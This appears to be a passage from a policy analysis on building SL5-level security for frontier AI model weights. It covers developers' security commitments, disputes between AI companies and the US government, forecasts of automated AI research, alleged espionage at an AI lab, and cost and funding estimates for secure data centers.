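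The companies' published commitments also stop short of SL5. Nevo's criticism of Google DeepMind's SL2 target for models that could help cause mass casualties was accurate but incomplete, because DeepMind's framework set higher targets for models with AI research capabilities. Its September 2025 version recommended SL3 for a model that substantially accelerates AI development and SL4 for one that can fully automate it. The Task Force designed SL5 for a developer approaching full automation, so even DeepMind's highest target was one level lower.

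Nevo's complaint was about OpenAI's April 2025 framework, which requires stronger security for models with "High" capability. For "Critical" models, OpenAI promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Neither commitment refers to a RAND level, so an outsider cannot tell which attackers OpenAI means to stop.

Anthropic has been more explicit about which attackers it does not expect to stop. The security standard it adopted in May 2025 for its most capable models was meant to stop criminals and most other non-state groups, but not sophisticated insiders or state operations aimed specifically at the company. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. To show that one company might be unable to achieve some safeguards, it cited RAND's conclusion that SL5 would probably need the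 national security community's help.

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes very similar defenses at an unnamed, possibly hypothetical AI lab. The lab limits how fast data can leave employees' devices, allows only approved software on them and requires several people to approve access to its most sensitive assets. These defenses are likewise not designed to stop nation-states or sophisticated insiders.

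The companies are moving by themselves, but only toward SL3 and perhaps SL4. Nevo attributes the shortfall to weak incentives, while Anthropic says a single company cannot do more. Both may be right. If the government offered vetting, testing and warnings, that would help show which explanation applies, because a company that declined the offer and stayed at SL3 could no longer blame a lack of help.

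### Whether the two sides can trust each other

All four kinds of help require a developer to let government staff see its systems, its people or its weaknesses. In 2026 two disputes made that harder.

The first dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026), and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In August a federal court in California ruled that one such designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law, 2–1. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's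 *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026), though Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

The government argued that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk, and the appeals court's majority accepted this. A military that depends on a model has reason to worry if the supplier can change or restrict it. Anthropic argues that the government may not punish a company for limiting how its product is used.

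The government's argument could apply to any developer in a shared program, since all of them can alter their own models. An SL5 site could ease the worry about secret changes if every change needed approval from both the company and the government. They would still have to agree by contract on who decides what the model is used for, and do so before the model was moved there, while the company could still refuse. A designated developer could also lose the classified contracts through which its staff might get clearances, so help with security should not depend on whether the government favors a company as a supplier.

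Some cooperation reportedly continued through the dispute. In April, Reuters relayed an Axios report that the NSA, part of the Defense Department, was using an Anthropic model despite the designation (*National Security Agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports*, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the report.

The second dispute, over research into breaking encryption, involves the NSA, which would probably do more than any other agency to help with SL5. Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two unnamed sources who said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused such research at the NSA's request. Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and Google's had nearly stopped in November. The NSA is reportedly considering further restrictions, including security clearances for researchers,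 but Reuters could not determine whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

The NSA said in a statement carried by The Straits Times that collaboration lets the companies develop technology securely and "at full speed with confidence". The case for its involvement is serious, since a method of breaking common encryption could expose governments, banks and ordinary users before they can replace that encryption. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on a podcast that the government was right to decide how companies conduct this work and who sees the results.

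Critics think the restrictions would not achieve their aim. The security expert Christopher Soghoian told Reuters that foreign companies would do the research that Americans could not. Geller (2026) reported in *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* that major companies and independent experts also expected controls to harm national security. Anthropic (2026), in a joint statement with OpenAI, defended testing models for code-breaking ability before release because finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

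The episode is partly encouraging for a shared program. Anthropic and OpenAI promptly reported the weaknesses they had found, consulted the government on what to disclose and when, and paused their research though no law required it. But the pause set Anthropic back nearly two months, according to one of Reuters' sources. If reporting a discovery leads to a long halt, the next developer has a reason to report later or to keep government testers away from its most interesting work. VandeHei also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, and compared the NSA's hidden role to "a secret regulatory regime".

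Foreign researchers have more to lose. One of Reuters' sources said the government might classify some non-American cryptographers' own work and then forbid them to access it. Researchers who feared the same at an SL5 site would be reluctant to work there, and the Task Force's plan depends on keeping such people.

American aviation faced a similar problem with pilots who feared punishment for reporting mistakes. NASA, which has no power over their licenses, now collects confidential safety reports for the regulator that does. An SL5 program could likewise assign vetting, testing and warnings to staff who have no power to restrict research, with written limits on what they may pass to the rest of the government. The NSA would find some of those limits hard to accept. If a tester inside a company's data center came across a new way to break encryption, the tester could hardly be expected to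 keep it from the agency. The agreement would therefore need a narrow exception for such discoveries, and the companies would have to know in advance what it covered.

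## How soon the protection will be needed

Agreements like these take time to negotiate, in addition to the years needed for chips and buildings. Whether a program would be ready in time depends on when SL5 could be available and when a developer will need it. These are separate estimates, though proponents tend to combine them into a single deadline. An engineer who has built secure sites can help estimate how long construction will take, but may know no more than anyone else about when AI will automate research.

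### How long the work takes

The oldest and longest estimate comes from the February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. Ladish reported RAND's suggestion that some of the necessary research and development might take as long as five years, but admitted to not knowing enough to judge it. In summing up, Ladish instead gave five years as the time to reach SL5 itself. This is more optimistic, because a company that has finished the research still has to order chips and construct a building.

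In May 2025 Thiergart described the Task Force's mission as giving US developers the option to deploy SL5 "within the coming three years", or by May 2028, and ideally sooner. Ten months later, Thiergart and colleagues gave the target in their draft standard as 2028 or 2029, which made the latest date as much as 19 months later.

Nevo's figure of two to three years is the time it would take to produce an option, counted from when the federal agencies start work. It looks tight if it has to cover a feasibility study, pilot sites and a full-scale national site one after another.

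| Source | Figure | What would be finished | Date this implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladish, February 2024 | Up to five years | Some of the research and development | Early 2029 |
| Thiergart, May 2025 | Three years, ideally less | The option of SL5 | May 2028 |
| Nevo, 2025 | Two to three years | The option of SL5 | December 2028 to December 2029, if work began in December 2026 |
| Thiergart and colleagues, March 2026 | 2028 or 2029 | The option of SL5, with activation within six months | 2028 or 2029 |

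None of these dates is for full operation. The job posting comes closest to giving a date for a building, since it lists an at-scale SL5 data center as the Task Force organization's goal for 2027.

The dates agree surprisingly well, but this is weak confirmation because Ladish was passing on RAND's figure, Nevo led the RAND work, and the Task Force took its target level from that work. The three-year figure may also be based more on when the protection is expected to be needed than on how long the engineering would take. In the same talk, Thiergart said that human-level AI might be less than two years away, that the work needed to happen in one to two years, and that the effort was probably already about three years late. Thiergart gave no schedule of tasks to support any of these numbers.

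### What would make it necessary

Ladish worried mainly about misuse. The talk mentioned a recent remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI systems might be able to help with biological weapons in two to three years, or by 2026 or early 2027. Even on this 2024 timeline, the protection would be needed about two years before the research was finished. Anthropic tightened its safeguards against this risk even earlier, in 2025, as a precaution.

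Nevo's trigger is the development of strategically important capabilities. Because it sets no date, it avoids relying on a forecast. But officials can't work backward from it to a start date, and an agency that prefers to wait can always say that those capabilities have not been developed yet.

The Task Force's trigger is more specific. Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 for a developer that is approaching fully automated AI research, and they cite two companies on the timing. OpenAI expected to have automated researchers by 2028. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thought AI might be one or two years from building its own successor without human help, which would be between March 2027 and March 2028 if counted from the draft's publication.

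Both companies have a commercial interest in making such predictions, since investors pay for expected progress. But if the predictions are right, the draft's target is too late by its own standard, because a developer that automates its research in 2027 would have to wait until 2029 for the option to become available.

Thiergart's argument for this trigger is about sabotage as much as theft. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, progress may compound, and a developer that loses weeks or months to a corrupted training run might never catch up. Thiergart didn't claim to know how long an interruption would have to be to have this effect. The argument implies that SL5 would still be needed if China matched the United States in AI, because each side would then gain more by disrupting the other.

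A thief can copy a partly trained model, so the weights also need protection before the trigger is reached. If a training run takes six months, protection must start at least six months before the capability appears.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

In November 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published the best outside evidence on automated research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's data on model performance, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to help from AI.

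The estimate is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Research also involves a lot of poorly defined work, such as deciding which experiment is worth running.

That range matters a great deal to someone planning a building. Suppose an AI developer had three years of work left before full automation at the old pace. The work would take 33 months at 1.1 times that pace, 26 months at 1.4 times, 18 months at double and 12 months at 2.9 times. These figures assume the pace stays constant from now on, but METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop it from rising further over the next year.

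Construction has not sped up in the same way. AI may shorten some of the software work that SL5 needs, such as writing proofs, but it does much less to shorten the wait for a back-ordered gas turbine. Faster AI research therefore brings forward the date the protection is needed much more than the date the site can be ready.

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz drew the most alarming conclusion from METR's work. His *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives a "naive extrapolation" that puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors, less than a year away. Mowshowitz also noted that the estimates could be off, bottlenecks could appear, or the effects could be smaller than expected.

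The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, published its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* in the same month. All its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would likely arrive in 2027 unless developers chose to slow down substantially. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up one company's research, so the forecast and METR's finding are probably not independent warnings.

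Others expect a much longer wait. In a November 2026 debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. But Erdil gave about a 20 percent chance that a rapid feedback loop would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's "full automation" is probably broader than the automation of AI research, so the forecasts differ partly because they are for different events.

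The METR episode also shows how late outsiders might learn that a trigger has been reached. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, but not yet by a factor of two. The private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure was plausibly higher. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models Anthropic had on July 15 had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In a securities filing on November 10, Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

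The gap between the models and the announcement was nearly four months. A delay that long would matter little to a three-year construction project, but it would use up most of the six months the Task Force allows for activation. A government acting on such a trigger would need at least the access METR had. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, because it could help other developers move faster. This is a reasonable precaution, but it prevents anyone without METR's access from checking the date.

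### Working back to a start date

The latest safe start date is the date the protection will be needed minus the time it takes to build. The table assumes the protection will be needed at the end of each year, which gives the builders the most time.

| SL5 needed by | Two-year build | Three-year build | Five-year build |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 (AI Futures Project) | End of 2025: too late | End of 2024: too late | End of 2022: too late |
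| End of 2028 (OpenAI's expectation; Erdil's 20 percent case) | End of 2026: last chance | End of 2025: too late | End of 2023: too late |
| End of 2040 (Erdil's median) | End of 2038 | End of 2037 | End of 2035 |

As of December 2026, every build time is too long to provide protection in 2027. If the protection is needed at the end of 2028, only the two-year build would be ready, and only if it starts immediately. If activating SL5 takes another six months after the site is ready, the build would have had to start by June 2026. A developer could avoid some of that delay by deciding early and moving in as the builders finish.

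The five-year column is too pessimistic in one respect, because some of that work has already begun. If the five years started in early 2024, they end in early 2029. Chip makers have improved confidential computing a great deal since early 2024, and the Task Force has been preparing since March 2025. The federal part of the work had no visible funding, so its five years had apparently not begun.

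The bottom row is misleading as a plan because, by definition, a forecaster thinks there is an even chance that the event comes before the median date. Someone who accepted Erdil's forecast and waited until 2037 to start a three-year build would have about a 50 percent chance of being late. A two-year build that starts now would finish as the period of Erdil's 20 percent risk ends. Whether an earlier start is worthwhile depends on its cost and how much harm it might prevent, neither of which can be inferred from a distant median.

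Erdil's forecast affects what to build first. Chips bought for a site in 2028 would be obsolete by 2040, and a building designed around them might be too. Research, standards and small test sites would lose less value if the need came late. People who expect the need in 2027 or 2028 have a much stronger reason to order a full-scale site, although if they are right, it would probably open too late for the first model that needs it.

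### Whether the most capable states are already trying

A developer might need SL5 sooner than any of these forecasts suggest if the most capable states already count its weights among their top priorities. Ladish said that SL4, the second-highest level, might be enough for a company that is number 400 on China's list, while SL5 is for a company near the top. There is a lot of public evidence about whether foreign states are interested in AI companies, but very little about where those companies rank.

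On July 21, 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept up with China's efforts to steal technology. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) quotes Frank Cilluffo, a former homeland security official, as saying that China's Ministry of State Security would now be looking at frontier model companies. H.R. McMaster, a former national security adviser, said that years of counterterrorism had drawn resources away from tracking the spies China was placing in American firms.

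These witnesses have relevant experience, and it would be strange if a major intelligence service ignored such companies. But in Defense One's account, none of them described a particular operation against a developer's weights. They were judging what China wants, and they were also arguing for more counterintelligence resources. The NSA's statement of December 2026 is stronger evidence, since the agency can see operations that former officials cannot, but it also lacked the details needed to distinguish a routine operation from a top-priority one.

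In other testimony that year, David Shedd, a former acting director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told a House committee that China combines hacking, human spies, academic partnerships and investment, according to IANS's *US warns China stealing AI secrets*. A former CIA officer told senators about a Google engineer who stole AI secrets for China and used them to build a company, according to Fox News' *Ex-CIA officer warns China using ‘largest intelligence apparatus in the world’*. But an employee who takes documents is the kind of insider that SL3 is meant to stop, and the case alone doesn't show that anyone mounted an OC5 operation.

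On October 9, 2026, federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, a Saudi national who had worked there since July 2025. According to the criminal complaint, summarized in the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI staff found a recorder around September 30 in a USB port on the back of a television in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper about two days earlier, and its contents were encrypted. Security cameras had recorded the engineer near the room on several dates, though the engineer had no authority to attend meetings there.

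Prosecutors later added allegations that suggest a link to a foreign government. They say the engineer uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*). They also say a Saudi military official bought the business-class tickets on which the engineer's wife and infant son left the country (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*). The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to pay the engineer's bail, whatever the amount.

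The charge covers only using, or trying to use, a device to intercept conversations. EconoTimes' *Jay Clayton Says AI Amplifies Risks to U.S. Digital Infrastructure* (2026) noted on October 17 that prosecutors had filed no espionage charge, even though Clayton, the director of national intelligence, was publicly linking the case to foreign competition in AI.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse at first kept the engineer in jail as a flight risk, then on November 24 allowed release on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," Tse said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The next day prosecutors asked the court to revoke the release, citing extensive communications with Saudi officials. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives December 3 as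 the hearing date.

Tse's remark was about the evidence prosecutors had offered for keeping someone in jail, and it did not settle whether the engineer was guilty. These reports describe no court finding that the engineer planted the recorder or worked for Saudi Arabia.

Even if every allegation is true, the case is little evidence about SL5. An employee with a homemade recorder is far less capable than an OC5 operation, and OpenAI's staff found the device within days. The recorder could capture conversations about research and strategy, but it could not copy a weights file of several terabytes. An air gap around the weights would not have prevented the recording, but a ban on electronic devices in rooms where people discuss sensitive research might have. So the case supports Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' concern about stolen techniques more than it supports a program to secure weights.

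The lack of a public OC5 case is not reassuring either, because clumsy operations are the ones that come to light. Ladish pointed out that most of the targets on leaked NSA lists had never appeared in publicly known attacks. If other top services are similar, the public record would look much the same whether or not a state had already copied an American model's weights. Ladish said in 2024 that this had probably happened, but did not claim to know of a case.

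This uncertainty is a reason to prepare early, but it doesn't prove that SL5 is overdue. A theft does serious damage only if the stolen model is dangerous or valuable enough, and Ladish thought 2024 models were not yet capable enough for their theft to be catastrophic. So the forecasts of automated research still matter even if top-priority operations have begun.

### If the need comes first

One response, which Nevo and RAND have both proposed, is to use small secure sites in an emergency. In May 2025, Thiergart still listed it as an open question whether developers could keep running models at all under SL5, but RAND's 2026 design suggests they can.

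The shelter has to exist before the emergency, though, and it would suit some triggers better than others. A finished model that can help make a weapon could stay there under tight limits. A model that automates AI research has to exchange a lot of data with outside experiments, and the developer would train its successors elsewhere. For the Task Force's main use case, a small site could protect one version of the model for a while but would slow its work considerably.

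No organization clearly advocates SL4 as a stopgap. IFP came close with its pilot cluster, but presented SL4 as a goal in its own right. Following the sequence RAND advises would also mean reaching SL4 on the way to SL5.

IFP estimates that SL4 itself would take a few years, so a developer that wants it as a fallback for 2028 should be building it now. SL4 is also least adequate for an AI that can do its developer's research, which is the model that most needs protection, because a state is likely to use one of its few top-priority operations on it.

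The remaining response is to slow AI development until the defenses are ready. According to Brinsa, Amodei called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down, but his stated reason was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, not that spies might steal it. Mowshowitz wrote that the companies could choose to stop, or others could stop them.

If 12 months of work remain before automated research and a secure site takes 24 months to build, developers would have to work at half their current pace for the site to be ready in time. By METR's central estimate, that would return Anthropic to roughly its speed before October 2025. If the site takes three years, developers would have to slow to a third of their current pace. Slowing down helps only if someone builds the site in the meantime. Every leading developer would also have to slow down, since a company that didn't would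 reach the dangerous capability without protection.

Waiting for an SL5 site would mean holding back AI research as a whole for a year or more. The 2026 pause in code-breaking research was somewhat similar, but it covered only one narrow field.

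## What a program would cost and who would pay

Starting early costs money even if SL5 is never needed, and advocates of an early start have published very little about the cost. Nevo's "tens of billions" of dollars appears to be the only public estimate for building full-scale SL5 facilities, and nobody seems to have published an itemized budget.

### What the published figures cover

Nevo's figure covers only the last of the sprint's three stages, the construction of full-scale sites. The essay gives no sum for research, the feasibility study, the pilots, staff vetting or the quarterly attack tests. It also does not specify whether the tens of billions include chips, which matters because computing hardware makes up about two-thirds of the cost of an ordinary AI data center.

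In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish roughly guesses that SL5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget. Security spending would then equal half of what the company spends on everything else.

The other proposals give even less cost information. In the overview of their draft standard, Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded racks, sealed buildings and a permanent vetting program, but give no prices. Neither NSPM-11 nor RAND's summary of its secure inference center gives a cost. Aschenbrenner wrote of spending trillions of dollars, but on the chips and power to build AGI.

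Research is the hardest part to price, since some of it may not succeed. Figures do exist for CAISI, which would do a small part of the early work. IFP puts the center's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year for its tasks under the AI Action Plan. Nevo's sprint would add to those tasks, starting with a share of the feasibility study. The shortfall of at least $69 million is tiny next to the price of a data center, but it could delay the feasibility study, which has to come before any construction.

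### How much data center the money buys

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gives a typical capital cost of $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, with $30 billion for computing hardware and $14 billion for buildings, electrical equipment, cooling, labor and land. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*, a weaker source, gives a slightly higher figure for data centers with NVIDIA's newer chips.

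If "tens of billions" means $20 billion to $90 billion, it would buy 0.45 to 2 gigawatts of ordinary data center capacity. An SL5 data center would cost more per gigawatt, but no source has measured how much more, so a premium of 25 to 100 percent is only an assumption. A 25 percent premium could cover chips at the usual price and nearly 80 percent more spending on everything else. A 100 percent premium could also cover custom hardware. Ladish's guess falls within the range, which is weak support for the assumption.

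| Site | Server power | Ordinary cost | With a 25% premium (assumed) | With a 100% premium (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small pilot that runs finished models | 10 megawatts | $440 million | $550 million | $880 million |
| Full-scale site | 1 gigawatt | $44 billion | $55 billion | $88 billion |

The pilot figures are probably too low, because a small site needs many of the same walls, alarms and shielding tests as a large one but has fewer chips to spread their cost over.

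With the premium included, Nevo's tens of billions would buy between 0.2 and 1.6 gigawatts, while IFP's zones for frontier AI would hold sites of at least five gigawatts. Even at Epoch AI's lower rate of about $30 billion per gigawatt of total facility power, which includes cooling and other overheads as well as servers, five gigawatts would cost $150 billion before any extra security. If companies supplied their own chips, the rest would cost about $48 billion, which is within Nevo's range. A feasibility study would therefore have to settle early who supplies the chips.

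The premium also depends on how early the builders plan for security. IAPS argues that security features are simpler and cheaper to include from the start than to add later, and for SL5 adding them later may be impossible.

Slow construction is expensive too. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), a one-year delay costs an illustrative 100-megawatt US data center more than $500 million over its life. If the loss grows in proportion to size, a commercial gigawatt site that opened a year late because of its shielding and inspections would lose more than $5 billion. A government site would lose less revenue, but the country would go without the protection for another year.

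### Guards, testing and idle chips

Owning and running a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $8.5 billion a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI datacenter cost breakdown*. That includes construction costs, spread over the life of the site, so adding it to the figures in the table would count the same money twice. Most of the annual cost is hardware, while electricity costs only about $590 million a year at the prices and usage Epoch AI assumes.

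The model has no separate line for armed guards, intensive vetting or attacks by skilled testers. If a gigawatt site employed 1,000 people for this work at $300,000 each, including training and equipment, they would add $300 million a year, or less than 4 percent, to the normal total. At the same cost per megawatt, a 10-megawatt pilot would cost about $85 million a year to own and run, and even 100 such people would add 35 percent. These staffing numbers are invented, but with more careful ones, security staff should still be a minor expense at a huge site and a major one at a pilot.

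Keeping a site ready could cost far more than guarding it, because chips lose value quickly while they sit idle until a developer needs them. Epoch AI estimates that an owner must recover about 24 percent of the price of servers and about 13 percent of the price of buildings each year to repay the investment. For a gigawatt site, that is roughly $7.2 billion a year for the chips and $1.8 billion for everything else, before any premium.

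The cheap way to keep the option open is therefore to finish the building without installing chips. Someone would then have to find a gigawatt's worth of chips within the Task Force's six months. A developer could move chips from its existing data centers, but a spy might have tampered with them during their years there. If chips were instead kept at the site, running government work on them in the meantime would recover some of the cost, provided the government has enough work to fill the site.

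### What slower research costs

RAND's experts argued most about the measures that could slow research, such as letting only a few dozen people access the weights or capping output rates. Supporters of a cap expected it to do little harm to honest users, while critics expected severe harm. RAND reported that estimates of what such measures would cost varied widely, but it did not convert any of the estimates into money.

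Counting only the cost of computing, a 10 percent slowdown in research at a gigawatt site would waste roughly $850 million a year. Confidential computing alone slowed training by 10 to 13 percent in Asad and Grunseid's Blackwell tests. An output cap would waste more than $4 billion a year if critics are right that it would halve useful work, or close to nothing if supporters are right.

A 25 percent construction premium, if all of it goes into the building, would cost about $1.4 billion a year over the life of the site. A 17 percent slowdown would waste the same amount. The size of the slowdown, which RAND's experts dispute, could therefore affect the total cost more than the price of shielded walls does. Trials at a small site could settle much of the dispute.

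These sums leave out researchers' salaries and any lead the developer loses to its rivals, which may be worth much more than the computing. They also leave out computing time lost to interruptions. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that this cost complicates decisions about containing a breach and recovering from it. Shutting down a gigawatt site for a week to investigate a suspected intruder would waste about $160 million, so the bonus of whoever can order a shutdown shouldn't depend on the training schedule.

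RAND judged that more constrained interfaces to the weights could significantly ease the trade-off between keeping the weights secure and letting more people work with them.

Protecting research techniques as well would add to the slowdown, because the strictest rules that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose would cover many more people than those who look after the weights.

### Next to what companies and the Pentagon spend

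Five large technology companies planned to spend as much as $828 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* (2026). Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026) puts third-quarter spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at more than $210 billion and their planned spending for the year at $720 billion to $740 billion. At the third-quarter rate, the four companies spend enough to cover the small pilot in less than ten hours and the full-scale site in 24 to 39 days.

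Based on this comparison, the industry can probably afford SL5. A company already planning to build a gigawatt site would pay only the premium of $11 billion to $44 billion. But a whole site is a big commitment for one company. It would take 25 to 40 percent of Amazon's $220 billion budget, the largest of the four. The biggest spenders are also not always the developers with weights to protect, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies.

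Suppliers, as well as money, would limit the program. Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late. A secure site would have to compete for the same suppliers, with stricter conditions.

The closest federal comparison is the Pentagon's "AI Arsenal". DefenseScoop's *DOD wants nearly $30 billion to modernize its AI supercomputing arsenal* describes a request of $29.5 billion for fiscal 2027 to build hardened, government-owned data centers at several sites and equip them with their first chips. The buildings would meet the rules for highly classified work, which cover much of the physical security that SL5 requires. At Epoch AI's figure for cost per gigawatt, the money would buy about two-thirds of a gigawatt, or 0.3 to 0.5 gigawatts with the assumed premium.

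The Pentagon has already asked for tens of billions of dollars for secure government computing, but its plan relies on money from a $350 billion package that needed separate approval from Congress. The Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the package was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). In the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, senators moved nearly $69 billion of the package, about a fifth of the total, into the regular defense budget. Of that, $15 billion goes to the Golden Dome missile shield and the F-35 fighter.

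NSPM-11 has a similar funding problem. The White House's $87.6 billion emergency request includes no dedicated money for the software that the June directives require, according to Lackey (2026), *The Pentagon's AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*. Lackey discloses working for a company that sells such software. But the gap is a bad sign for a secure data center, which costs far more than software and has fewer people in the Pentagon waiting to use it.

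### Who pays, and who then controls the site

Under Nevo's plan, the government would own the full-scale site. Developers would not have to recover the premium from their customers, so they could move in without putting themselves at a cost disadvantage to their rivals. But a company that expects a place at a federal site later has less reason to pay for SL4 now. The government would also decide which developers could use the site, which would give it considerable power over any developer it was in dispute with.

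Under federal ownership, Congress would also have to keep funding the site. A building may last for decades, but a frontier site needs new chips every few years, at around $30 billion per gigawatt each time. If Congress skipped one of those purchases, the site would still be very secure, but its hardware would be obsolete.

A compulsory standard makes the companies that create the risk pay for security and leaves them in control of their models. If it binds every frontier developer, none of them falls behind the others by complying. It still favors the largest developers, because vetting programs and tests cost much the same whether a company has one site or ten. Companies also have an incentive to meet the letter of the rules as cheaply as possible, so the standard needs outside inspectors. A voluntary standard such as the Task Force's would cost companies just as much to meet but wouldn't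 protect them from rivals that spend less on security, so it is hard to see who would adopt all of it.

Donors have paid for much of the early work. Gifts funded RAND's 2024 report and part of its 2026 design, and the Task Force began as a project inside a charity, the Institute for Security and Technology. Donors can act before Congress does, and the results of the work they fund can be public. At Epoch AI's ordinary rate, building the Task Force's 1 to 2 megawatt mock data center and filling it with current chips would cost $44 million to $88 million, which a large foundation could afford. A full-scale site would cost hundreds of times as much. Donors also cannot make anyone use what they paid for, and they choose which threats the designers study first.

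The government could instead promise to buy computing from a site that passes an SL5 test. A private company would build the site at its own risk, and taxpayers would owe nothing if the site did not pass. Renting a 10-megawatt pilot would cost roughly $110 million to $170 million a year at Epoch AI's rate plus the assumed premium, not counting the extra security staff. Five years of rent would about equal the cost of construction.

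For a pilot, a purchase promise looks better than federal ownership. Several builders could compete, and the government would have a strong reason to insist on an honest test because its own secrets would be inside. The supplier would keep its property, and the government would control only the capacity it rents. But to protect the models, the contract would have to require the same security for every other copy of the weights, and a developer might turn down a small contract with such a demanding condition. A purchase promise works less well for a full-scale training site, because few builders would risk $55 billion on a promise that depends on future budgets.

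Washington could also offer companies quicker permits and power, instead of money, in return for tight security, as IFP proposes. In the Carnegie Endowment's model, a year's delay costs a gigawatt site more than $5 billion, so opening a year sooner would be worth roughly that much, or nearly half of the $11 billion premium at the low end of the assumed range. Opening two years sooner would cover most of it. If the premium were $44 billion, the high end of the range, faster power would cover only a small part. The government would also have to be willing to withhold the faster connection from a company that failed the security test, even though it wants as many data centers as possible.
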